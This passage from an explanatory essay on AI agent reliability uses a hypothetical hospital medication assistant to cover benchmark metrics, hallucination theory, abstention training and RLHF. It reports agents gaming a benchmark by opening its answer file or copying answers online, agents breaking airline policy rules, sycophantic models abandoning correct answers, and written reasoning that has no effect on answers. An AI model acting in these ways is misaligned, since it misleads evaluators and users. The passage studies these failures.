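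The comparison makes the lag look more exact than it is. Robustness makes up a third of the overall figure, and most agents already score close to 1 on it, so that third has little room to rise. An agent can also score well by failing consistently. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy gets an overall score of 0.82, above the 0.79 of GPT-5.5, which answers 62.8% of the questions correctly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton measures but keeps them separate, and recommends that testers set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. That is a better model for a hospital, where handling faults well does not make up for giving wrong doses.

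Outcome consistency has improved little. From OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, from 33.2% to 62.8%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Consistency also varies greatly with the kind of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, where there are fewer possible ways to proceed.

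Across runs, agents are more consistent in which types of action they take than in the order they take them. A programming agent might edit the code before writing tests in one run and write the tests first in the next. The result may be equally good, but the different order makes it harder to audit the work or undo part of it. Resource use also varies between runs, typically by about 20% to 40% of the average, based on the resource scores.

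Earlier consistency figures from this study are too low. *New Paper*, the February 2026 announcement of the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one on which the system succeeded four times out of five. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36.

Rewording a request causes most agents more trouble than the injected faults do. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 kept only 73% of its accuracy when the questions were paraphrased. It kept 87% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to a small number of valid tool calls, whereas a reworded GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search. GPT-5.5 kept 95% on average.

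Some of this sensitivity may come from the paraphrases themselves, because GPT-4o did not always preserve the task when it wrote them. In one published example, a request to fly with three checked bags becomes a request that mentions three bags in total. In another, a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower becomes one that names Paris, which makes it easier. The first example uses a different paraphrasing style from the main results.

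The fault test is also milder than a rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. These retries clear about nine in ten faults before the agent sees them, so only about 2% of calls return an error. The high scores show that most agents cope with occasional errors of this kind, but a hospital would want to know more than that about how an agent handles an outage of its records system.

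Calibration has improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination has not kept pace. The most accurate agent, at 80%, has a discrimination score of just 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If it wrote medication lists, its confidence would be almost useless for choosing which ones a pharmacist should check, even if developers had trained its average confidence to match its accuracy. For τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues write that discrimination has generally improved in recent models, but in one figure caption they describe most models' confidence as carrying no information about correctness. Twenty-six tasks are probably too few to settle the question.

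Agents now break far fewer rules. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model, released by Anthropic in March 2024, broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 5%. The remaining violations can be serious. Tasks where GPT-5.2 broke a rule had an average severity of 0.625, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Across all models, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

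### Why identical runs differ

A model's temperature setting controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. Even at zero, where the computer always takes the most probable token, the same input often produces different answers. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

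A company's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference may change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

The variation that remains at temperature zero matters more in longer tasks. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, explains that temperature zero confines this variation to the few items where two options are nearly tied. An agent's run contains many more choices, and one early change can alter everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that temperature zero never reduced the variation across ten runs of each agent with identical settings. For one combination of model and agent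 program, the variation rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. A gain of three percentage points in a single run may therefore be noise.

Rounding is unlikely to explain all the variation in the Princeton results. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran them at their default temperatures. GAIA tasks also send agents to the web, where pages change. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, to isolate the model's contribution to the variation. It sets the temperature at 1.0, the usual default, to measure agents as people use them.

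A system's total score can stay the same across runs while its individual answers change. If a second run got 50 more questions right but missed 50 that the first run had answered correctly, the two scores would be equal. *MemCode* (2026) describes six runs of a 1,540-question test of long-term memory at temperature zero. The totals differed by at most 13 questions, but they don't show how many individual answers changed. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) finds similar totals with changing individual results in agents that use websites, so it reports both the share of tasks solved in any of three runs and the share solved in all three.

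Newer models show the same gap between occasional and repeated success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. Applied to the results in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, this method shows that GLM-5.3-Flash solved 15 of 48 tasks on all three attempts, 11 on some attempts and 22 on none. In a group of 18 tasks that required a change of course, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was consistent on the tasks labelled "stop", solving each one either on all three attempts or on none.

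Three or five runs can reveal inconsistency but can't rule it out. An agent that fails 45% of the time on a task still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of one programming task for each pairing it compares. Even if all 52 runs succeeded, the failure rate on that task could plausibly be as high as about 5.6%, thousands of times the hospital's limit.

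### Wrong answer keys and other limits

A flawed benchmark can also make a good agent look unreliable. Some of the airline tasks that the Princeton researchers removed had answer keys with the wrong passenger details. Others required an agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, or to act on dates that had already passed. An agent that correctly and confidently refused would fail the task and appear overconfident.

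Counting only the 26 sound tasks raised accuracy and calibration substantially. In an earlier edition of the results with 13 agents, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks gives accuracies from 21% to 59% and calibration scores from 0.29 to 0.74. Its page for the sound tasks gives accuracies from 32% to 83% and calibration scores from 0.39 to 0.93. Consistency did not improve reliably, perhaps because a wrong answer key can mark the same correct action as a failure every time.

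While checking their testing program, the researchers found that agents taking GAIA could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to copies of the benchmark online. They blocked access to both for the final version, but earlier GAIA scores may have overstated what the agents could do.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with only one scaffold (the program that gives a model its instructions and runs its tools) for each. A different scaffold could produce a different profile. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgements, which the researchers have not yet validated against human judgements. All these measures of success are based mainly on results. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, so a system could have a perfect pass^k and still fall short of their standard.

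### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two models with the same accuracy below 100% can differ in ways that matter, because one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks each time. In Appendix B of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues respond to some people's view that developers need only make models more capable. They accept that this holds at 100% accuracy, since a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they say that current models are far from that point and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks.

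The objection has more force than this reply allows, since consistency becomes unavoidable well before accuracy reaches 100%. However the failures are spread, a system with 99% accuracy must have a pass^8 of at least 0.99^8, or 92%. The Princeton scores show the beginnings of this. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. (The fifth highest belongs to Claude 3 Haiku, which is consistent because it fails nearly everything.)

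Accuracy and the overall reliability score also rise together across the 15 agents, with a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But part of this follows from how the researchers calculate predictability. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score rises whenever its accuracy does. The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency alone is only about 0.43.

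At present, accuracy leaves much of an agent's reliability unexplained. On GAIA, one agent with 30.8% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.73, while GPT-5.2, with 33.2% accuracy, has an outcome consistency of 0.58. The most accurate agent also has poor discrimination, which is further evidence that greater capability does not improve every aspect of reliability.

Future, harder benchmarks matter less to a hospital, because its task stays much the same from year to year. A model might one day write medication lists almost perfectly. But at 99.9% accuracy, 1,000 of the hospital's million lists a year would still be wrong, even though outcome consistency would be at least 0.996. Pharmacists could not tell from that score which lists were wrong, or whether the mistakes were misspelled names or fatal doses.

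## Training a model to state facts and to admit when it does not know

A wrong list does no harm if the assistant withholds it and refers the patient to a pharmacist. Developers therefore use post-training both to make more of a model's statements true and to make the model abstain, or decline to answer, when it is likely to be wrong. How well this works depends partly on why models hallucinate.

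### Why errors arise even from true training text

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would make errors after its initial training even if every sentence it learned from were true. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

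Their proof connects writing true sentences with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the sentences are true ones like those in the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. For each sentence, the test asks whether it is valid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every sentence. Kalai and colleagues count a sentence as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

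error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the chance that a sentence the model writes is wrong, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test sentences that it sorts wrongly. V is the number of valid sentences and E is the number of errors, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all sentences above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. If δ is zero and the model misjudges 10% of claims about birthdays, at least 19.5% of the birthdays it states must be wrong.

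Any false sentence that the model rates above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/E. If such sentences make up 5% of all possible errors, the model writes them at least 5% of the time. The model may also rate some true sentences below the threshold. A calibrated model puts the same total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True sentences can account for at most V/E of the model's probability there, because each has a probability of 1/E or less, so errors must account for the rest. Adding the two amounts gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because true and false sentences each make up half of the test.

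Training tends to make δ small. It rewards the model for giving high probability to the training text, so if the model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the sentences above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve the fit. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

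### Facts that appear only once

How often a model misjudges a claim depends on the kind of fact. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a name, so a model can state it reliably only if the training text contained it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from the text with a method devised by the mathematician Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 200 are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

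The exact theorem includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If s is 20%, E is 364 and δ is zero, the bound is about 19% with a billion examples but under 8% with a million, so the theorem is much more informative for large collections than for small ones. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient training method whose error rate comes close to the bound, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for facts of this kind.

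A hospital should therefore expect a model to recall the usual dose of a common painkiller far more reliably than the ingredients of a drug brand sold only in one small country. A hospital that tested the model mostly on common drugs would miss this weakness.

Errors also occur when the data have a pattern that the model cannot represent. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word based on the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all of ten trials when asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models receive words as tokens and not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps, spells the word out and correctly counts one. Kalai and colleagues also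 list unfamiliar questions, problems too hard for any computer to solve in practice, and falsehoods copied from the training text as causes of error.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, and even a guess with a 1% chance raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives some, but may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

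Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. For a threshold of 90% the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points, so the 30% guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average. In general, an answer with probability q of being right earns

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. A model that maximises its score will therefore answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). Some school exams have long deducted points for errors, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

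Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in mainstream benchmarks. If they appeared only in special hallucination tests, a model that abstained sensibly would still fall behind in the rankings that attract most attention. This is a plausible account of developers' incentives, but the paper contains no experiment showing that changing public benchmarks reduces hallucinations. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that a model's behaviour changes greatly with the rewards developers use in post-training.

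### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model questions with correct answers and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable. This can make the model less factual. If a model has no information about a person, training it to state that person's birthday also trains it to state birthdays it has no information about.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of post-training on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table shows Llama's average results when it had no documents to consult. The last column can be calculated from the others.

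| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32% | 53% | 15% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 25% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning that includes "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 20% | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 37% | 63% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% | 40% |

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers stopped it from abstaining and raised its error rate from 53% to 75%. In a variant called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues first sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". Llama then abstained on nearly half of the test questions, but the answers it gave were no more accurate than before, so it withheld right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

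R-Tuning worked better on Qwen, where the share of answers that were right rose from 27% to 46%, although the model abstained on 79% of the questions. The trained model also abstained on 91% of a set of school maths problems, although the training was not meant to affect maths and the original model got 83% of the problems right.

### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning and gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. For each question, the training program samples a group of responses and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one error. If the program rewarded only correct answers, both would receive −1, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Under TruthRL, the abstention scores above average and becomes more probable. If a group contains more correct answers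 than errors, an abstention scores below average and becomes less probable, which discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer.

This change in the reward cut Llama's error rate from 53% to 21%, while the share of correct answers fell by about one percentage point. Training with the same method but rewarding only correct answers raised the error rate to 63%. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other trained models answered nearly all of them wrongly. These comparisons support Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to guess, at least for models of this size.

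Even so, 40% of the answers that Llama gave after this training were wrong. The reward permits such a rate because, by the formula above, a penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which means that a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which raises the confidence threshold for answering to 75%. On CRAG, with documents supplied, errors fell from 19.4% to 15.8% and correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. They prefer the original reward because it gives a better balance, which they measure by subtracting the percentage of errors from the percentage of correct answers. This measure gives errors and correct answers equal weight. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error deducted 9, the more cautious model would do better, scoring about −92 per 100 questions against −118. Both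 would score lower than a model that never answered, which would get 0.

Different uses call for different confidence thresholds, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) train a single model to follow a threshold that the user states in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. An earlier attempt by other researchers failed because the model behaved the same whatever the threshold.

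He and colleagues trace the failure to a common step in reinforcement learning, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation (a measure of how spread out they are). In a group where half the answers are right and half wrong, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of 1 and −1, while a penalty of 9 gives rewards of 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets of rewards into 1 and −1, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. He and colleagues leave out the division. They also gradually scale down the rewards at high thresholds, because very large penalties would otherwise make training unstable.

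As the target accuracy rises from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rises from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. It therefore misses the 90% target by about nine points on average. It does much better in mathematics, where its accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American school competition, generally meets or exceeds the target.

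The model did worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, it fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, which implies that only about 8% of the answers it gave were right. A 30-billion-parameter version did little better, falling short by 37 points. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model little chance of telling which questions it can answer. But a model should abstain when it lacks the relevant fact, so this is a serious failure of the training.

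A hospital would also need a far stricter target than He and colleagues used. They trained with targets up to 90% and tested with targets up to 95%. If the assistant could be wrong on at most 1 in 100,000 lists, the threshold would be 99.999% and the penalty 99,999 points.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can instead train the model to attach a confidence to each answer and let the hospital set its own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the reward

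c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. The squared term is the Brier score, also used in the Princeton study. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70% confidence, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. If it claims certainty, the average falls to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. Honest confidence pays best, and so does choosing the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding calibration alone would leave a loophole, since a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated.

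Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. Their method reached 62% accuracy, compared with 63% after ordinary training for correctness, and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. On six other benchmarks, without further training, the gap was 21 points with their method and 46 with ordinary training. Ordinary training had made the gap on these benchmarks larger than it was in the original model, but a hospital still could not rely on confidence figures that are off by an average of 21 points.

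Changing the prompt costs much less than retraining. *I-CALM* (2026) changes only the prompt, which asks the model for its confidence and states the payoffs for right answers, errors and abstentions. Results from Damani and colleagues suggest that instructions alone may have a limited effect. When they prompted the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, but they did not test stated payoffs.

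The confidences can also be coarse. When He and colleagues used this method, every confidence the model stated was a multiple of 10%. A hospital using such a model would accept the same answers with a threshold of 91% as with one of 99%.

### Why discrimination sets the limit

To decide which answers to withhold, a hospital needs a model whose confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration does not ensure this. The ability to separate them is called discrimination, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

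In the tests by Damani and colleagues, training corrected one model's confidence figures but did not make them better than a simpler score at picking out errors. That model's calibration gap was only 0.03, and its discrimination was 0.69. The simpler score, the average probability that the conventionally trained model gave to the tokens of its answer, had a calibration gap of 0.36 but slightly better discrimination, at 0.72.

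Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A confidence threshold withholds 45 of the answers, 25 wrong and 20 right. That leaves 5 errors in 55 answers, so the error rate falls from 30% to 9%. Withholding the same number of answers can give very different results, as the next table shows. The table assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

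| Discrimination | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Errors left in 55 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 13.5 | 31.5 | 16.5 (30%) |
| 0.69 | 19 | 26 | 11 (20%) |
| 0.86 (the example) | 25 | 20 | 5 (9%) |
| 1 (perfect) | 30 | 15 | 0 |

Raising the threshold withholds more wrong answers but also more right ones. If all of Version B's roughly 1,000 wrong lists a year could cause harm, the threshold would have to withhold about 990 of them to meet the hospital's limit of 10. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would also withhold about 79% of the correct lists if the score's discrimination were 0.86, and about 95% if it were 0.69.

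In the better of these cases, about 785,000 correct lists a year would go to pharmacists. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 39 people a year, and those people would also make mistakes. The remaining 10 errors would be among only about 214,000 lists, so the assistant would meet the annual limit but not the rate of 1 in 100,000. Patients with unusual combinations of drugs would probably wait for a pharmacist most often, because the assistant is least certain about their lists.

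Agreement between repeated answers to the same question can also serve as a confidence score. But Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that such methods cannot detect errors a model makes consistently, like those the steady hospital assistant makes with some patients.

A single threshold also fails to account for how serious an error is, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge about their scheme. A hospital would want much greater certainty about a blood thinner than about a vitamin tablet.

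### Current scores on factual questions

Benchmarks that count abstentions separately show how models behave without special training to abstain. *SimpleQA Verified* has 1,000 short questions, such as on what date the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, which a model must answer without searching the web. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) selected them from the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA. They removed wrong answer keys and near-duplicates, including most of 119 questions about the founding of Colombian towns. They also favoured questions that leading models got wrong, so the error rates are higher than ordinary users would see.

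The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that were correct. When the benchmark appeared in September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6. F1 gives only limited credit for abstaining. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts, so one more guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For a model at 55.6, that threshold is about 28%, so the 30% guess is still worth making.

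*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test in which Wikipedia supports every answer, so the facts were very probably in the model's training text. Errors are more likely to come from failed recall than from facts missing from that text.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on abstention. The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for errors and gives zero for abstentions. Guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark was new. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13.

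Artificial Analysis reported that, by April 2026, the highest accuracy was 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its strongest setting, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so a model can lower it by abstaining. Different models led the two rankings, which suggests that knowing more facts and recognising when one is missing are partly separate abilities. Even the lowest hallucination rate is high for a critical use. A model that answered half the questions correctly and had a rate of 17% would answer 8.5% of all questions wrongly, which is about one in seven of the answers it gave.

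In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. The company keeps some questions private, and scores on the public and private questions differ by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. Models that had memorised the public questions would have scored noticeably higher on them.

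Trivia scores cannot tell a hospital its own failure rate, since most of what goes into a medication list comes from the patient's records.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers have claimed to prove that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects such arguments. One numbers every possible model and every possible question, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question, including any model a developer might use to check another.

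The logic is sound, but it has little bearing on ordinary facts. The argument relies on correct answers chosen to make the models wrong, whereas a patient's allergy does not depend on a model's output. The argument also counts every output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know."

Another argument relies on Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model answering this question must be wrong in infinitely many cases. But their theorem allows the model to answer only yes or no, so it cannot say that it does not know. Infinitely many cases can also be a tiny share of the total. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but they become ever rarer among larger numbers.

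They also argue that a finite model cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. This is true and fits the bound from facts that appear only once. It limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but the model can still decline to answer the others.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no post-training. A system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered those questions, did sums and otherwise said "I don't know". This is consistent with their theorem, because such a system is not built to match the training text and so has a large δ. Mohsin and colleagues partly concede the point when they write that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". The two groups disagree mainly about whether a system has to answer every question.

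Kalai and colleagues have the better argument on that question, since few critical uses require an answer to every possible question. But their example avoids errors by answering very few of them. They cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid sentences or leave out many valid ones. The experiments with abstention show the same trade-off. Neither side has proved how many lists an assistant could write at a rate of one harmful error in 100,000.

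Leaving out uncertain information can also be unsafe. If the assistant is unsure about a heart drug and omits it from a patient's medication list, the patient could die even if every line on the list is true. To abstain safely, the assistant would have to flag the omission for a pharmacist or withhold the whole list.

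## Training a model to reason and act correctly

The hospital assistant could have every relevant fact and still miscalculate a dose or open the wrong patient's record. To reduce such errors, developers mostly use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can come from human ratings, a program that checks the final answer, or a judgement of each step.

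### Learning from human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns from many of these choices to give higher scores to answers that people are likely to prefer. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

Training a model on human ratings of its answers reduces errors that raters can notice, such as ignoring part of a request, but does much less about errors they miss. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a user asks whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The drug would lower her risk of a stroke but could cause internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor would need time to judge the model's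 answer, so a hurried rater may reward whichever answer sounds more confident.

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which can make a model sycophantic, or prone to pandering to the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a study in which models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

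*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how a slight bias among raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose raters choose an agreeable wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time. The usual kind of reward model then scores the agreeable answer higher by the logarithm of the odds of that choice, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers normally add a penalty, of strength β (beta), for moving away from the original model. In the model that best balances reward against this penalty, the odds of giving the agreeable answer rather than the correct one are e^(0.2/β) times the original odds. If β is 0.1 and the original model gave both answers equally often, the odds become e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives the agreeable answer 88% of the time.

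Yet ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. On questions of opinion, the final model in every family was more sycophantic than the base model. But training on preferences made no difference in SmolLM3 and added only 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3. Most of the increase in both families had come earlier. A second test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user. For SmolLM3, this rate rose from 24.5% to 53.4% during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then fell during training on preferences.

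These results don't rule out reinforcement learning from human feedback as a cause, because the models were trained on preferences with simpler methods, which adjust a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined two Llama models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and attributes their growing indifference to truth to that training. But a developer who removed the bias only from the ratings could still end up with an assistant that changes a correct dose because a doctor questioned it.

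### Learning from answers a program can check

For many mathematics problems, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and score it 1 or 0. For code, it can run tests. This reward directly favours correct calculations and working programs, whatever a rater would think of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says such a reward can be imperfect but must be "reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task". Even in mathematics, a checking program can reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format.

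In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training on small Qwen3 models that could search medical documents before answering. With search but no further training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.5% on seven medical benchmarks. Rewarding it for correct final answers raised the average to 56.5%.

Rewarding only the final answer gives a model full credit for a correct answer even when its reasoning is wrong. If the hospital assistant misread a patient's weight as half the true figure and then doubled the dose by mistake, the dose would be correct, and training would make both errors more likely. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that such rewards can also encourage pattern-matching instead of reasoning through a problem.

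Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original final answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. If cutting the reasoning makes almost no difference, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. Clear, complete reasoning should lead to the same answer both times.

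Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise with checkable answers. Accuracy improved, but the reasoning had less effect on the answer in 19 of the tasks and became a less complete basis for it in 17. On tasks where the reasoning became both unimportant to the answer and unclear, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. A pharmacist who checked a dose by reading such a model's reasoning could be reading a justification that had played no part in choosing the dose. Yu and colleagues partly remedied the problem by adding rewards for reasoning that affected the answer and was complete, which improved both measures and kept accuracy as high as before.

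### Rewarding individual steps

When a model takes twenty steps and reaches a wrong answer, scoring the answer 0 does not show which step was wrong. Developers can therefore score the steps as well. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), scoring steps has improved reasoning more than scoring answers alone, particularly in mathematics, but a system that scores steps is harder to build.

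Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians to write criteria for five parts of a medical decision: asking a clear question, finding evidence, judging it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the result. They reduced 26 draft criteria to 15 by merging those that overlapped, rewriting those that seldom applied, and removing those that nearly every step met or failed. During training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged each step against the relevant criteria. The training program compared the step with others taken in similar situations and calculated

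credit for a step = answer score + 0.05 × step score

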